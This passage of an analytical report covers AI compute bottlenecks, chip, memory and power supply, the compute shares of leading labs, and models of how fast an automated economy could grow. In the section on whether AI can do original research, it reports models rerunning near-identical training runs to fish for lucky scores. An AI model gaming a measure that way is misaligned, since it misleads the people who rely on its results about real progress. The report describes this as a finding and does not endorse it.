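Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from what AI companies have bought. They assembled 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with headcounts, wages, compute and the rental price of chips. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, so the companies should have bought far more compute per researcher if the two are good substitutes, and hardly changed the mix if they are strong complements.

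The first version of the model uses raw compute as the input and gives an elasticity of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so labour could easily substitute for compute. The second uses the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives an elasticity of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing unless the laboratory can also run more large experiments.

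The results differ because large experiments became more expensive while compute became cheaper. If the price of a unit of compute halves while the largest models become ten times as big, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. If we count raw compute, laboratories bought more as it got cheaper, which suggests that they were substituting it for staff. If we count large experiments instead, laboratories spent a growing share of their money on them even as they became more expensive relative to staff, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

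Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute in every company and every year. A different constant ratio would not affect the estimates, but a ratio that changed over time could bias both. The assumption weakens the second version most, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which a year later still describes the findings as inconclusive.

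### Would scarce compute stop the loop?

With so little direct evidence, Epoch AI used evidence from other industries to argue for a strong bottleneck. Davidson quotes the argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One study estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. According to Epoch AI, a similar value in AI research would end any software-only explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson calculates that it would limit software progress to about six times its present speed, and that published estimates for the wider economy imply limits between 2 and 100 times the present speed.

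He doubts that these figures carry over. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could change it by many powers of ten. They also measure labour by the number of workers, but AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Economists find elasticities closer to 1 over longer periods, perhaps because firms reorganise around whichever input is plentiful. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganise their research within weeks.

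Davidson also finds the low limits implausible, because abundant researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the code. Similar efforts would gain far less in a washing-machine factory. He thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute (hardware multiplied by software efficiency) at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

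He also argues that the scarce input is experiments rather than compute. If software becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and that better software doesn't let laboratories run more of those, because the largest models grow too. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade without slowing progress. This gives his view some support but doesn't settle the question, because laboratories also hired many more researchers in those years and might have progressed faster with more large experiments.

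In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill point out that fixed compute weakens the loop even at the top of Davidson's range, where an elasticity of exactly 1 means there is no ceiling. They guess that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending, which cuts the returns to research to a third. Estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, which suggest an explosion when researchers are the only input, then fall to 0.4 to 0.6, which suggests a fizzle.

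Forethought starts from higher returns, about 1 to 4, because it allows for new capabilities and for improvements added after a model's initial training. It then makes a similar correction for fixed hardware, which lowers the range to 0.5 to 2. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as progress, so a better estimate of the elasticity wouldn't settle it.

Knowing whether small experiments reveal what works in large models might help answer this question. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But predicting how a known method scales is easier than predicting whether a new one will still outperform it at full size. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also propose testing how well algorithms that work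 in small training runs carry over to large ones.

A software lead can keep widening on fixed hardware only if the elasticity is above 1 and returns are above 1, or if the elasticity is 1 and returns are above 3 (assuming compute's share is two thirds). Nobody has yet shown that either condition holds. A lead that is large for a year or two and then shrinks requires much less, and could occur even with an elasticity somewhat below 1.

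### Room for improvement and training time

Software can't improve forever on the same chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) very roughly estimates that efficiency could rise a trillionfold, or 12 orders of magnitude, before reaching physical limits. It assumes that the first AI to match top human experts will take 10^29 operations to train, against about 10^24 for a person's learning. Closing that gap would account for five of the 12 orders of magnitude. The other seven would come from surpassing the brain, and are closer to a guess. Two factions with equal hardware would be level again if both reached the limit, but the limit seems too distant to restrain a leader soon.

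Training time could matter much earlier. Forethought estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months. If each generation of software could be at most ten times as efficient as the last, and each took three months, efficiency could improve at most 10,000-fold a year. Once both factions improve at this rate, a leader one generation ahead would stay ten times ahead.

Developers can avoid some of this delay by continuing to improve a model after its initial training, or by using part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. In an example from Forethought's report on automated research, a developer uses a 30-fold gain to cut training time to a third and still has a tenfold gain left for a larger system. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much slow processes like training would hold back an automated laboratory.

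### Can AI do original research yet?

In the production function, AI labour is as good as human labour, but tests in 2026 suggest that this is not yet true of original research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report an Epoch AI experiment in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training technique. The experiment compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Apparently by copying older techniques, Sol achieved 35% of that method's gain on a generous reading and 15% after an adjustment for slower training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

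Both models also reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). This also matters for the elasticity, because labour replaces compute through well-chosen experiments, and these agents wasted some of their compute.

Newer models that had probably seen the method during training did better but still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, by partly reconstructing the method from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. So executing an idea is still difficult for these models, as is coming up with one, though Owen and Bye say recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

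*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports a similar split between engineering and judgement. Agents spent six days and thousands of dollars of compute on the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

Other results are more favourable. Chan and colleagues cite cases where AI beat human experts on a safety research problem and at predicting which research ideas would work. Prediction is especially relevant because a laboratory that can tell in advance which ideas will fail needs fewer experiments.

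A faction's lead also depends on what kind of improvement it makes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two kinds: getting more AI research from each unit of compute, and reducing the share of tasks that only humans can do. Research tasks in the model are complements, so a leader that only runs more copies of its AI still has to wait for its human staff to do the rest. As long as some tasks require humans, making AI more capable is a better way to pull ahead than making it more efficient.

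### Does better software pay for more chips?

A software lead can also help a faction get more hardware. If two companies sell the same kind of AI output at the same price, and chips are their only cost, the one that gets 1.7 times as much output from each chip can pay 1.7 times as much per chip and still break even. A rival that lags in quality would also have to sell at lower prices. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a company six months behind would be selling performance that had lost nearly three quarters of its price since the leader introduced it.

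Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a second feedback loop, in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue buys compute, and compute improves the AI. They think this is already happening within single firms. In their model, the loops' contributions add up, and growth accelerates when the total exceeds 1. Research productivity rises by 9% per point, and the software loop would need 15% to reach 1 on its own, so it contributes about 0.6. Compute and data bought with revenue would have to contribute the other 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues don't estimate whether they do, and they expect the revenue loop to be slower.

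Some software leads wouldn't bring in much money. AI might become very good at optimising algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the result, without becoming much better at the work customers pay for. A faction with that kind of lead would need investors or a government to finance its chips.

The calculation for single firms also assumes that a company can buy more chips without much affecting their price. In a shared shortage, the leader drives the price up by spending its extra revenue on chips, and until suppliers expand, every additional chip it buys is one that a rival doesn't get.

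## How short are chips, memory and electricity today, and does the shortage hold the leaders back?

A leader can outbid its rivals for chips, but it can't buy more than suppliers make, so how long a shortage lasts depends on how quickly suppliers can expand. Some need less than a year to install new equipment, while others are already taking reservations for the 2030s.

### Lithography machines and wafers

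ASML (2026) puts its 2026 capacity at about 65 standard EUV machines. It plans to increase that by 30% in 2027, to about 85, and in July it was looking into another 30% increase for 2028, to about 110. The planned and possible percentage increases are the same for its immersion machines, which print the coarser layers with deep ultraviolet light, starting from a capacity of about 130 in 2026.

By October, ASML expected its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 to fall short of demand, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). The company is looking for ways to add more than the second 30%, and some customers have asked about orders for 2029 and 2030.

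These figures are yearly deliveries. Fabs keep their machines for years, so the number in use would rise even if deliveries stopped growing. ASML also sells upgrades that let installed machines process more wafers. Upgrades and servicing brought in €3.3 billion of its €11.7 billion of sales in the third quarter, which was more than it had forecast.

TSMC will spend $60–64 billion on expansion in 2026, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Between 70% and 80% will go to its most advanced chip-making, and another 10–20% to packaging, testing and related work. Most of the money won't produce chips soon. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two after that, according to the chip-industry site SemiWiki. A new *node* (a generation of chip-making technology) takes TSMC five to seven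 years to develop, build fabs for and bring to full output.

The fabs that open in the next two years are therefore mostly ones that TSMC planned some time ago. On its October call with investors (张 2026, *台积电法说会*, in Chinese), TSMC gave dates for four new 3-nanometre fabs, two in 2027 (Taiwan and Arizona) and two in 2028 (Taiwan and Japan). It also expects to more than double its yearly capacity for newer 2-nanometre chips in 2027, though from a small base. Those chips brought in 8% of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 33% for 3-nanometre chips.

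TSMC has some quicker options, such as getting more wafers out of existing lines or converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre work. Conversion helps customers who want the newer chips at the expense of those who want the older ones.

In July, TSMC's finance chief told investors that he foresaw no bottlenecks in these plans. In October he said that equipment supply was tight, but that TSMC had arranged its needs with suppliers well in advance. A competitor that decided to build fabs today would not have such arrangements in place.

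### Advanced packaging

TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity is growing much faster than its wafer production. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) estimates that packaging capacity will grow 80% a year through 2027 and describes packaging as a tighter constraint than wafers. One plant, a converted display factory, should pass 40,000 wafers a month by late 2026. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) reports market talk that TSMC's total CoWoS output will reach at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027.

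Borecraft is a small site and Chen's figure is a rumour, so neither number is firm. But it makes sense that packaging can expand faster than fabs. Chen says packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to deliver, and converting an existing building saves construction time.

TSMC's advanced chip packaging, CoWoS, was still in short supply in mid-2026. Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, reports that outside packaging firms were expanding too. If capacity grows by 80% a year, packaging will probably stop being a bottleneck before wafers or memory do.

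### Memory

The *supply response* in memory, meaning the new capacity that suppliers build when a shortage raises prices, has so far been tiny. DRAM is the ordinary working memory of computers and phones, and HBM is a form of it. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* cites Counterpoint Research figures showing that worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, at just under $200 billion, while shipments measured in bits rose by only about 4%.

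A 369% rise means revenue was 4.69 times as high. Shipments rose 4%, so the average price was about 4.5 times as high. A 10% rise in price therefore came with roughly 0.25% more memory shipped. That describes only the first year or so of the shortage, and supply should respond more once new factories open.

The average price of memory reached $1.90 a gigabit. In the last big memory boom, in 2018, server memory peaked at about $1 a gigabit. The price of the newest high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is heading for $4.

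Such prices give Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron a strong incentive to expand, and they can afford to. Samsung alone made an operating profit of about $80 billion in the quarter. Suppliers still expect supply to stay tight into 2028 and beyond. Building a memory fab is much like building a logic fab, so it probably also takes the two to three years that Wei gives for construction. Manufacturers may also fear building too much. Howell (2026) warns in *Beyond the Memory Cycle* that the present shortage could end in overcapacity.

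Total memory shipments were almost flat, so AI data centres got more memory mainly because other buyers got less. Phone and PC shipments fell by about 20%. AI demand also extends beyond HBM, because AI agents need ordinary servers with ordinary memory. That part of the market grew even faster than HBM revenue, which nearly doubled, so HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell. A group of rich customers therefore still grew quickly even though memory makers barely raised their output.

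### Electricity

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the power capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts in late 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State. People disagree about whether electricity is now the main limit.

Connecting to the US grid takes a long time. Grid operators first study every new power plant and large customer to see whether the network needs upgrading. According to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in*, the median power plant waited less than 20 months for this in 2005, but later waited 55 months. Utilities don't usually connect customers they can't reliably serve. Fortune (2026) reports that data centres may therefore have to wait years for full service, or accept a provisional connection that the utility can interrupt when the grid is under strain.

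Electrical equipment is scarce too. The Information reported that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, one of its largest, might eventually have as many as 20 buildings, but that the grid could supply only eight until new transmission lines were ready. Transformers, which adjust the voltage before power enters the buildings, were so hard to get that an OpenAI manager said the company had almost considered assembling its own.

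In December 2025, though, Epoch AI argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Part of the case for this view is that electricity itself isn't running out, and Works in Progress blames the grid connection process instead. Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* argues in its title that energy has become the limit, but it quotes Juan Arismendi-Zambrano of University College Dublin, who thinks the problem is mostly local. Large data centres are built faster than the grid around them can expand, so a company that can build elsewhere can avoid the problem.

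A company can also generate its own power. The American think tank IFP considers this the most viable near-term option, because new transmission lines and grid connections can take ten years, whereas on-site gas turbines can provide hundreds of megawatts.

The leaders can afford expensive electricity. Using a gigawatt all year takes 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which cost about $0.9 billion at 10 cents each. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), while its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. That works out to very roughly $13 billion per gigawatt per year, so doubling the price of electricity would make compute about 7% more expensive. That is too small an increase to deter a company whose rivals are waiting for the same chips.

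Data centres that want to generate power on site also face a long wait for gas turbines, however. In July, Martucci (2026) reported in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* that the manufacturer was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. If its 116-gigawatt backlog fills the years until then, it will deliver about 25 gigawatts a year, to utilities and other customers as well as data centres. Orders have since slowed but are still strong, according to Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders*.

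TSMC has good reason to judge the power supply correctly, because its new fabs would be wasted if customers' chips sat in warehouses. It sent its own teams to check on construction and power at American data centres, and Wei told investors in October that the cloud companies were well prepared. He had reason to reassure investors, so this is only moderate evidence. Still, OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025. Electricity seems to delay particular sites and favour companies that can pay to bypass the grid, more than it limits total data-centre capacity. That could change if data centres keep growing at this pace, since turbine makers can't triple their output every year.

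### Why compute grew faster than the factories

None of these suppliers is close to tripling its output in a year, yet Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Better chips partly explain this. The large cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and each dollar buys about 30% more computing power than the year before. Together, these trends imply that computing power grows about 2.2 times a year (1.7 × 1.3). Epoch AI puts the combined growth between a doubling and a tripling.

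Some of the growth also comes from taking factory capacity away from other products, as in memory. At TSMC, high-performance computing, which covers AI accelerators and server processors, made up 68% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to 张. Phones made up 21%. If high-performance chips displaced everything else that TSMC makes, revenue from them would rise by just under half, and after that it could grow only as fast as TSMC's total. Revenue from AI accelerators alone could grow somewhat more, but the extra capacity would have to come from processors that AI data centres also need.

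### Who has the compute

Who owns compute differs a lot from who uses it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had the most, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the total. But Google rents much of this out, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use.

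Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds up different chips by comparing how many 8-bit operations each can do per second at its peak. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. A chip's actual usefulness depends on the work it is doing.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and running finished models for customers. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

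| Developer | Median estimate (millions of H100-equivalents) | Range | OpenAI's lead over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | – |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 1.1 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 1.5 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 1.8 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 2.8 |

The ranges are widest for DeepMind and Meta because Epoch AI has to estimate how much of their parent companies' AI computing goes to cloud customers, advertising and recommendations. DeepMind may well have had more compute than OpenAI.

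At the end of 2025, no developer was far ahead in hardware. OpenAI's 1.5-fold advantage over Anthropic was smaller than the advantage a six-month software lead would give if software improved threefold a year. This fits the levelling claim, but it doesn't show that shortages kept the gaps small, because all five developers could also raise very large sums of money.

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, but buyers need weeks or months to install them. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them; if it takes six, about 12 million were running and the five used about half.

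### How leaders outgrow the total supply

The leaders can still expand by taking a larger share of the world's compute. A company's compute is its share multiplied by the world total, so if the total triples and the company's share rises by a third, its compute quadruples. OpenAI's compute has roughly quadrupled each year since 2023, including in 2025, when the world total tripled.

In an illustration that Epoch AI calls naive, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it each year, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, doubles in about two and a half years, and reaches roughly 80% within five. The table shows the calculation from a starting total of 100 units, assuming that nobody retires any chips.

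| Year | World total | The two leaders | Everyone else | Leaders' share of the total | Leaders' share of that year's new compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% | – |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 220 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 580 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 1,420 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 2,980 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 3,820 | 84% | 95% |

In the sixth year, the two leaders would need more new compute than the world makes, and the last column suggests they would run into trouble earlier. To reach 84% of the stock, they would have to take 71% of all new compute in the fourth year and 95% in the fifth, which would leave almost nothing for Google, Meta or any company in China. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute and have their own uses for it, but they would have to rent out nearly everything they add, or stop adding. A share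 of about half, which takes three years in this example, is much more plausible.

The result is also sensitive to the growth rates. If the leaders grew 3.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, they would have 43% of the total after five years. If the total only doubled each year while they quadrupled, they would reach 80% in two years. Epoch AI warns that the evidence isn't enough to establish stable trends, since the fourfold rate comes from two years of OpenAI's growth and the threefold rate from a single year of global growth. The starting share of 20% is also the top of the estimated range of 15–20%. All five developers together start from 38% and, at the original fourfold and threefold rates, would reach 100% in under three and a half years.

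### What 2026 has added

The leaders have kept growing quickly. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, three times what it spent in 2025. With 30% more compute per dollar, that would buy nearly four times as much compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, and its spending on compute reportedly doubled between the first quarter and the second. The cloud companies' forecasts pointed to the world's total compute growing about as fast as it did in 2025. So the gap in growth rates behind Epoch AI's illustration seems to have lasted into a third year.

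The shortage did raise the leaders' costs. The price of renting an accelerator for an hour rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. Under the R* rule, such a price rise should hurt the buyers who earn the least from each chip the most.

One of the sellers, xAI, was a competitor. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year. On the December 2025 estimates, moving 300,000 H100-equivalents from xAI to Anthropic would have raised Anthropic's computing capacity from 1.9 to 4.7 times xAI's. The true effect is smaller because xAI was also expanding its second site, to a planned 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

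OpenAI's plans suggest its growth will slow. It expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its power capacity will have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2025, down from threefold. In the past two years its compute per unit of power rose by about a third each year, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. If that continues, 2.5-fold growth in power means about 3.3-fold growth in compute. If both leaders grew at that rate while the world total tripled each year, they would have only about 35% of it after five years. But if the total grew 2.5-fold a year, which is well within Epoch AI's range, they would again be on course for more than 80%. The remaining room could therefore last about five and a half years or about fifteen, depending on whether the world total grows 2.5-fold or threefold a year, which nobody can yet forecast.

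### After the room runs out

Once the leaders use nearly all the world's AI compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI calculates that maintaining fourfold growth would then require investment to more than double every year, even after allowing for better chips. Annual spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If it were $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks growth like this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. Even with enough money, chipmakers might not get the machines they need in time, as ASML's plans to add about 30% a year suggest.

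Even if spending stayed flat, the stock of compute would keep growing for years, and chips would keep improving. This limit applies to the leaders as a group, so one can still pull away from the other if its share of new compute is larger than its share of the existing stock.

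## How fast could automated industry grow before energy, materials and building time limit it?

Chipmakers and power companies still need human workers to expand. If robots and AI did all the work, an economy could grow about as fast as its equipment could produce copies of itself. Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates that speed from records of what American industries buy from one another. Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, considers his estimate conservative because it assumes full automation but no other new technology.

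### Growth from a table of purchases

An *input-output table* lists what each industry buys from every other industry to make a dollar's worth of its own product. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder's essay *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he used it in 1945 to project US steel needs in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points.

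Binder uses the 2017 table, which divides the economy into about 400 industries, and adds data on the equipment and buildings that each one owns. If nobody consumes anything, all output has three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of every industry's yearly output. A gives the materials and services each dollar of output uses up, D gives the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B gives the equipment an industry needs per dollar of yearly output. An economy growing at rate g must therefore put gBx into new equipment. The *Von Neumann growth rate* is the highest g at which all the industries can keep growing together. Finding it is an eigenvalue problem, and the solution also gives the mix of industries that can sustain this rate.

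Suppose an economy makes only machinery and electricity. Each year it makes 100 units of machinery, which takes 20 units of electricity. Factories need one unit of machinery for each unit they make in a year, and power stations need five for each unit of electricity, so the economy has 100 units in factories and 100 in power stations. If a tenth of this machinery wears out each year, 20 of the 100 new units are replacements and 80 are additions, so the economy grows by 80/200, or 40% a year.

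If power stations needed twice as much equipment, the total would be 300 units, of which 30 would wear out. Replacing those would take 30 of the new machines, and the other 70 would give growth of 23%. If power stations needed only the original amount of equipment, better factories could raise growth to at most 90%, even if the factories needed no equipment at all.

In Binder's full model, the economy grows fastest when construction makes up nearly 20% of output, up from about 5% today, and machinery makes up 17%, up from 1%.

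### What each limit costs

Binder's growth rates are continuously compounded, so a rate of 0.59 a year multiplies output by e^0.59, or about 1.8, each year. Each row of the table also includes the limits in the rows above it.

| Limits included | Rate with plants run as in a wartime emergency | Rate with plants never idle |
|---|---|---|
| Wear and materials only | 0.85 (doubles in 10 months) | 1.38 (6 months) |
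| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.20 (7 months) |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.95 (9 months) |
| Consumption | 0.32 (26 months) | 0.57 (15 months) |

Emergency running means round-the-clock shifts with normal stops for maintenance. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the two columns, which gives an estimated doubling time of roughly 9 to 14 months.

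Replacing human labour costs surprisingly little. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000, which is plausible if factories make robots in numbers similar to cars, because the two use much the same kinds of parts. A robot working around the clock in place of people who cost $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. His assumption about computing relies on an estimate of how much is needed to match a human brain, and the plausible range for that estimate spans a factor of 10,000. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much as he assumes, the emergency rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46. Commenting as djbinder, he accepts that AI needing 1,000 times as much computing could be a strong drag on growth, though he doesn't expect that to last.

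Mining slows growth even less, because it is a small part of the economy. Miners dug ore with about 2% copper in 1900 and dig about 0.5% today. Binder estimates that an economy ten times the present size would be mining 0.15% ore, and that its copper mines would need 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne. But even if mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed 20 times as much equipment, the growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75. Below roughly 0.1%, copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock, and the energy needed to extract them rises at least a hundredfold. Most wiring could switch to aluminium before ore got that poor. Some rarer metals have worse substitutes. Dysprosium, for example, goes into the magnets of motors that run hot, and magnets without rare earths store about a tenth of the energy.

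Energy is a much bigger problem. About 1,500 billion barrels of recoverable oil remain. Binder estimates that building up to an economy twice today's size would take 700–1,000 billion barrels, and that building up to one five times today's size would take more than remain. Gas and coal would last longer, but burning them on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. In an economy that runs entirely on electricity, at the equipment costs projected for 2030, the growth rate before accounting for construction delays is 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four-hour batteries.

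That makes the 14-month figure seem too fast for a faction that gives up fossil fuels. To get it, Binder doubles the equipment needs of mining and drilling to account for both costlier mining and the switch to clean energy. This lowers the rate only from 0.79 to 0.70, whereas his explicit calculation for solar with batteries lowers it to 0.45. He writes in the essay that, at today's production costs, an electrified economy would take closer to two years than one to double.

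Construction delays slow growth because materials in unfinished buildings produce nothing. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, materials held there for two years could otherwise have more than quadrupled. Materials arrive gradually during construction, so their average wait is about half the construction time. Binder assumes an average wait of six months for buildings, or about a year of construction, and one month for equipment. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. An average wait of two years for buildings would lower the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.49 a year, even with no wait for equipment.

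Chip factories like TSMC's take years longer than that. Binder doubts that they would hold the economy back, because they are a small part of the equipment it needs and it could build more of them to make up for the wait. He hasn't looked at this in detail, though, and concedes that his tables might hide a chip bottleneck inside a larger industry. The tables list average purchases, so they can't show when only one company makes a particular machine.

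He also leaves order queues out of his delays. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* counts the time it takes to make a turbine or transformer, but not the years a buyer waits for a production slot. That omission is reasonable for an economy that already has enough turbine factories, but a faction starting from today's economy would have to join the queue, which now runs to 2031.

Consumption has the largest effect in the table and is also the easiest to change. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double about every 20 months, and factions that fear being overtaken might reinvest nearly all of theirs.

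### The first doubling

The rates in the table apply once an economy has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine tools. Its electricity industry is already large and needs a lot of equipment to expand. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity output takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

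In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) reach a somewhat lower figure by looking at components. The world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The part most likely to run short is the precision *reducer*, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A fairly simple humanoid uses six reducers of one type and four of another. The world makes about three million of the first type and two million of the second each year, so even if robot makers got every one, they could build only about 500,000 of these humanoids a year.

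Reducers are much easier to make than chips, so this limit could rise quickly. If robots suddenly became useful enough at the end of 2027 to set off a rush of orders, Denain and Rivière think production of 5–10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is plausible, and that more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Robots with very dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers each. Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories and don't account for robots building robots, which could speed up production after the first few waves.

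Their historical cases include American fighter plane production, which was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year during it. The wartime rate is faster than the 1.8 to 2.6-fold in Binder's model with delays. But a single industry can take steel, workers and car factories from other industries, as memory makers now divert chips from phones, and a whole economy can't do that because it has no other industries to draw on.

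### Could doublings take weeks?

The third part of Binder's series estimates how fast industry could grow if producers chose their methods to suit cheap robot labour and rapid growth. They would no longer need offices or driver's cabs. They could also use lighter machines that wear out sooner, since a machine built to last 30 years would spend most of its life as a negligible part of a much larger economy. Some old methods would become attractive again, such as those of a 1947 American steel mill, which employed many more people than a modern one but used less equipment per tonne. With such changes, Binder's central estimate of the growth rate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, a doubling every four to eight months. This estimate is less certain than the earlier result, partly because the limits on how light equipment could get are engineering estimates by the AI model Claude that aren't based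 on measurements.

Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that later doublings could take weeks or even days. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* divides the process into three phases: AI directs human workers, then machines copy themselves without human help, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom. A common argument for such speeds is that fruit flies, which are also physical, can double their numbers in days. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls this weak evidence on its own, because nobody knows whether the analogy holds for AI. Epoch AI could think of only one public example that works through the engineering, Binder's work on solar power.

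That work, the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, starts from *energy payback time*, the time a power system takes to produce the energy used to build it. If payback takes a year, the system's growth rate can't exceed 1 a year, even if nothing else limits it. For present-day solar panels in an electrified economy, Binder puts payback at about 1.6 years, which limits growth to 0.64 a year. His alternative is a thin plastic film that rolls out over the ground like farm sheeting and needs to last only a year. Including batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, its payback time would be about ten days. After he adds the energy for the factories and the time to build them, the system could double in 16 days at best. Delays in moving materials would stretch this to at most about a month.

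Parts of this system exist only in laboratories. One battery catalyst, for example, would have to last a year and researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 100 terawatts of power, about five times what the world uses now, although seawater contains more iodine and other designs might not need caesium. (Any steady growth eventually runs out of planet. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate that electricity demand growing at 15% a year would exhaust all the energy available on Earth within decades.)

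More seriously, the calculation covers only energy. With today's technology, free energy would raise the growth rate of the whole economy from 1.15 to just 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Binder thinks robots and chips could be harder to speed up than energy, and has no comparable estimate for them. So there is a decent case that energy wouldn't prevent monthly doublings, but there isn't yet one that a whole economy could double that fast.

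### Why many economists expect much less

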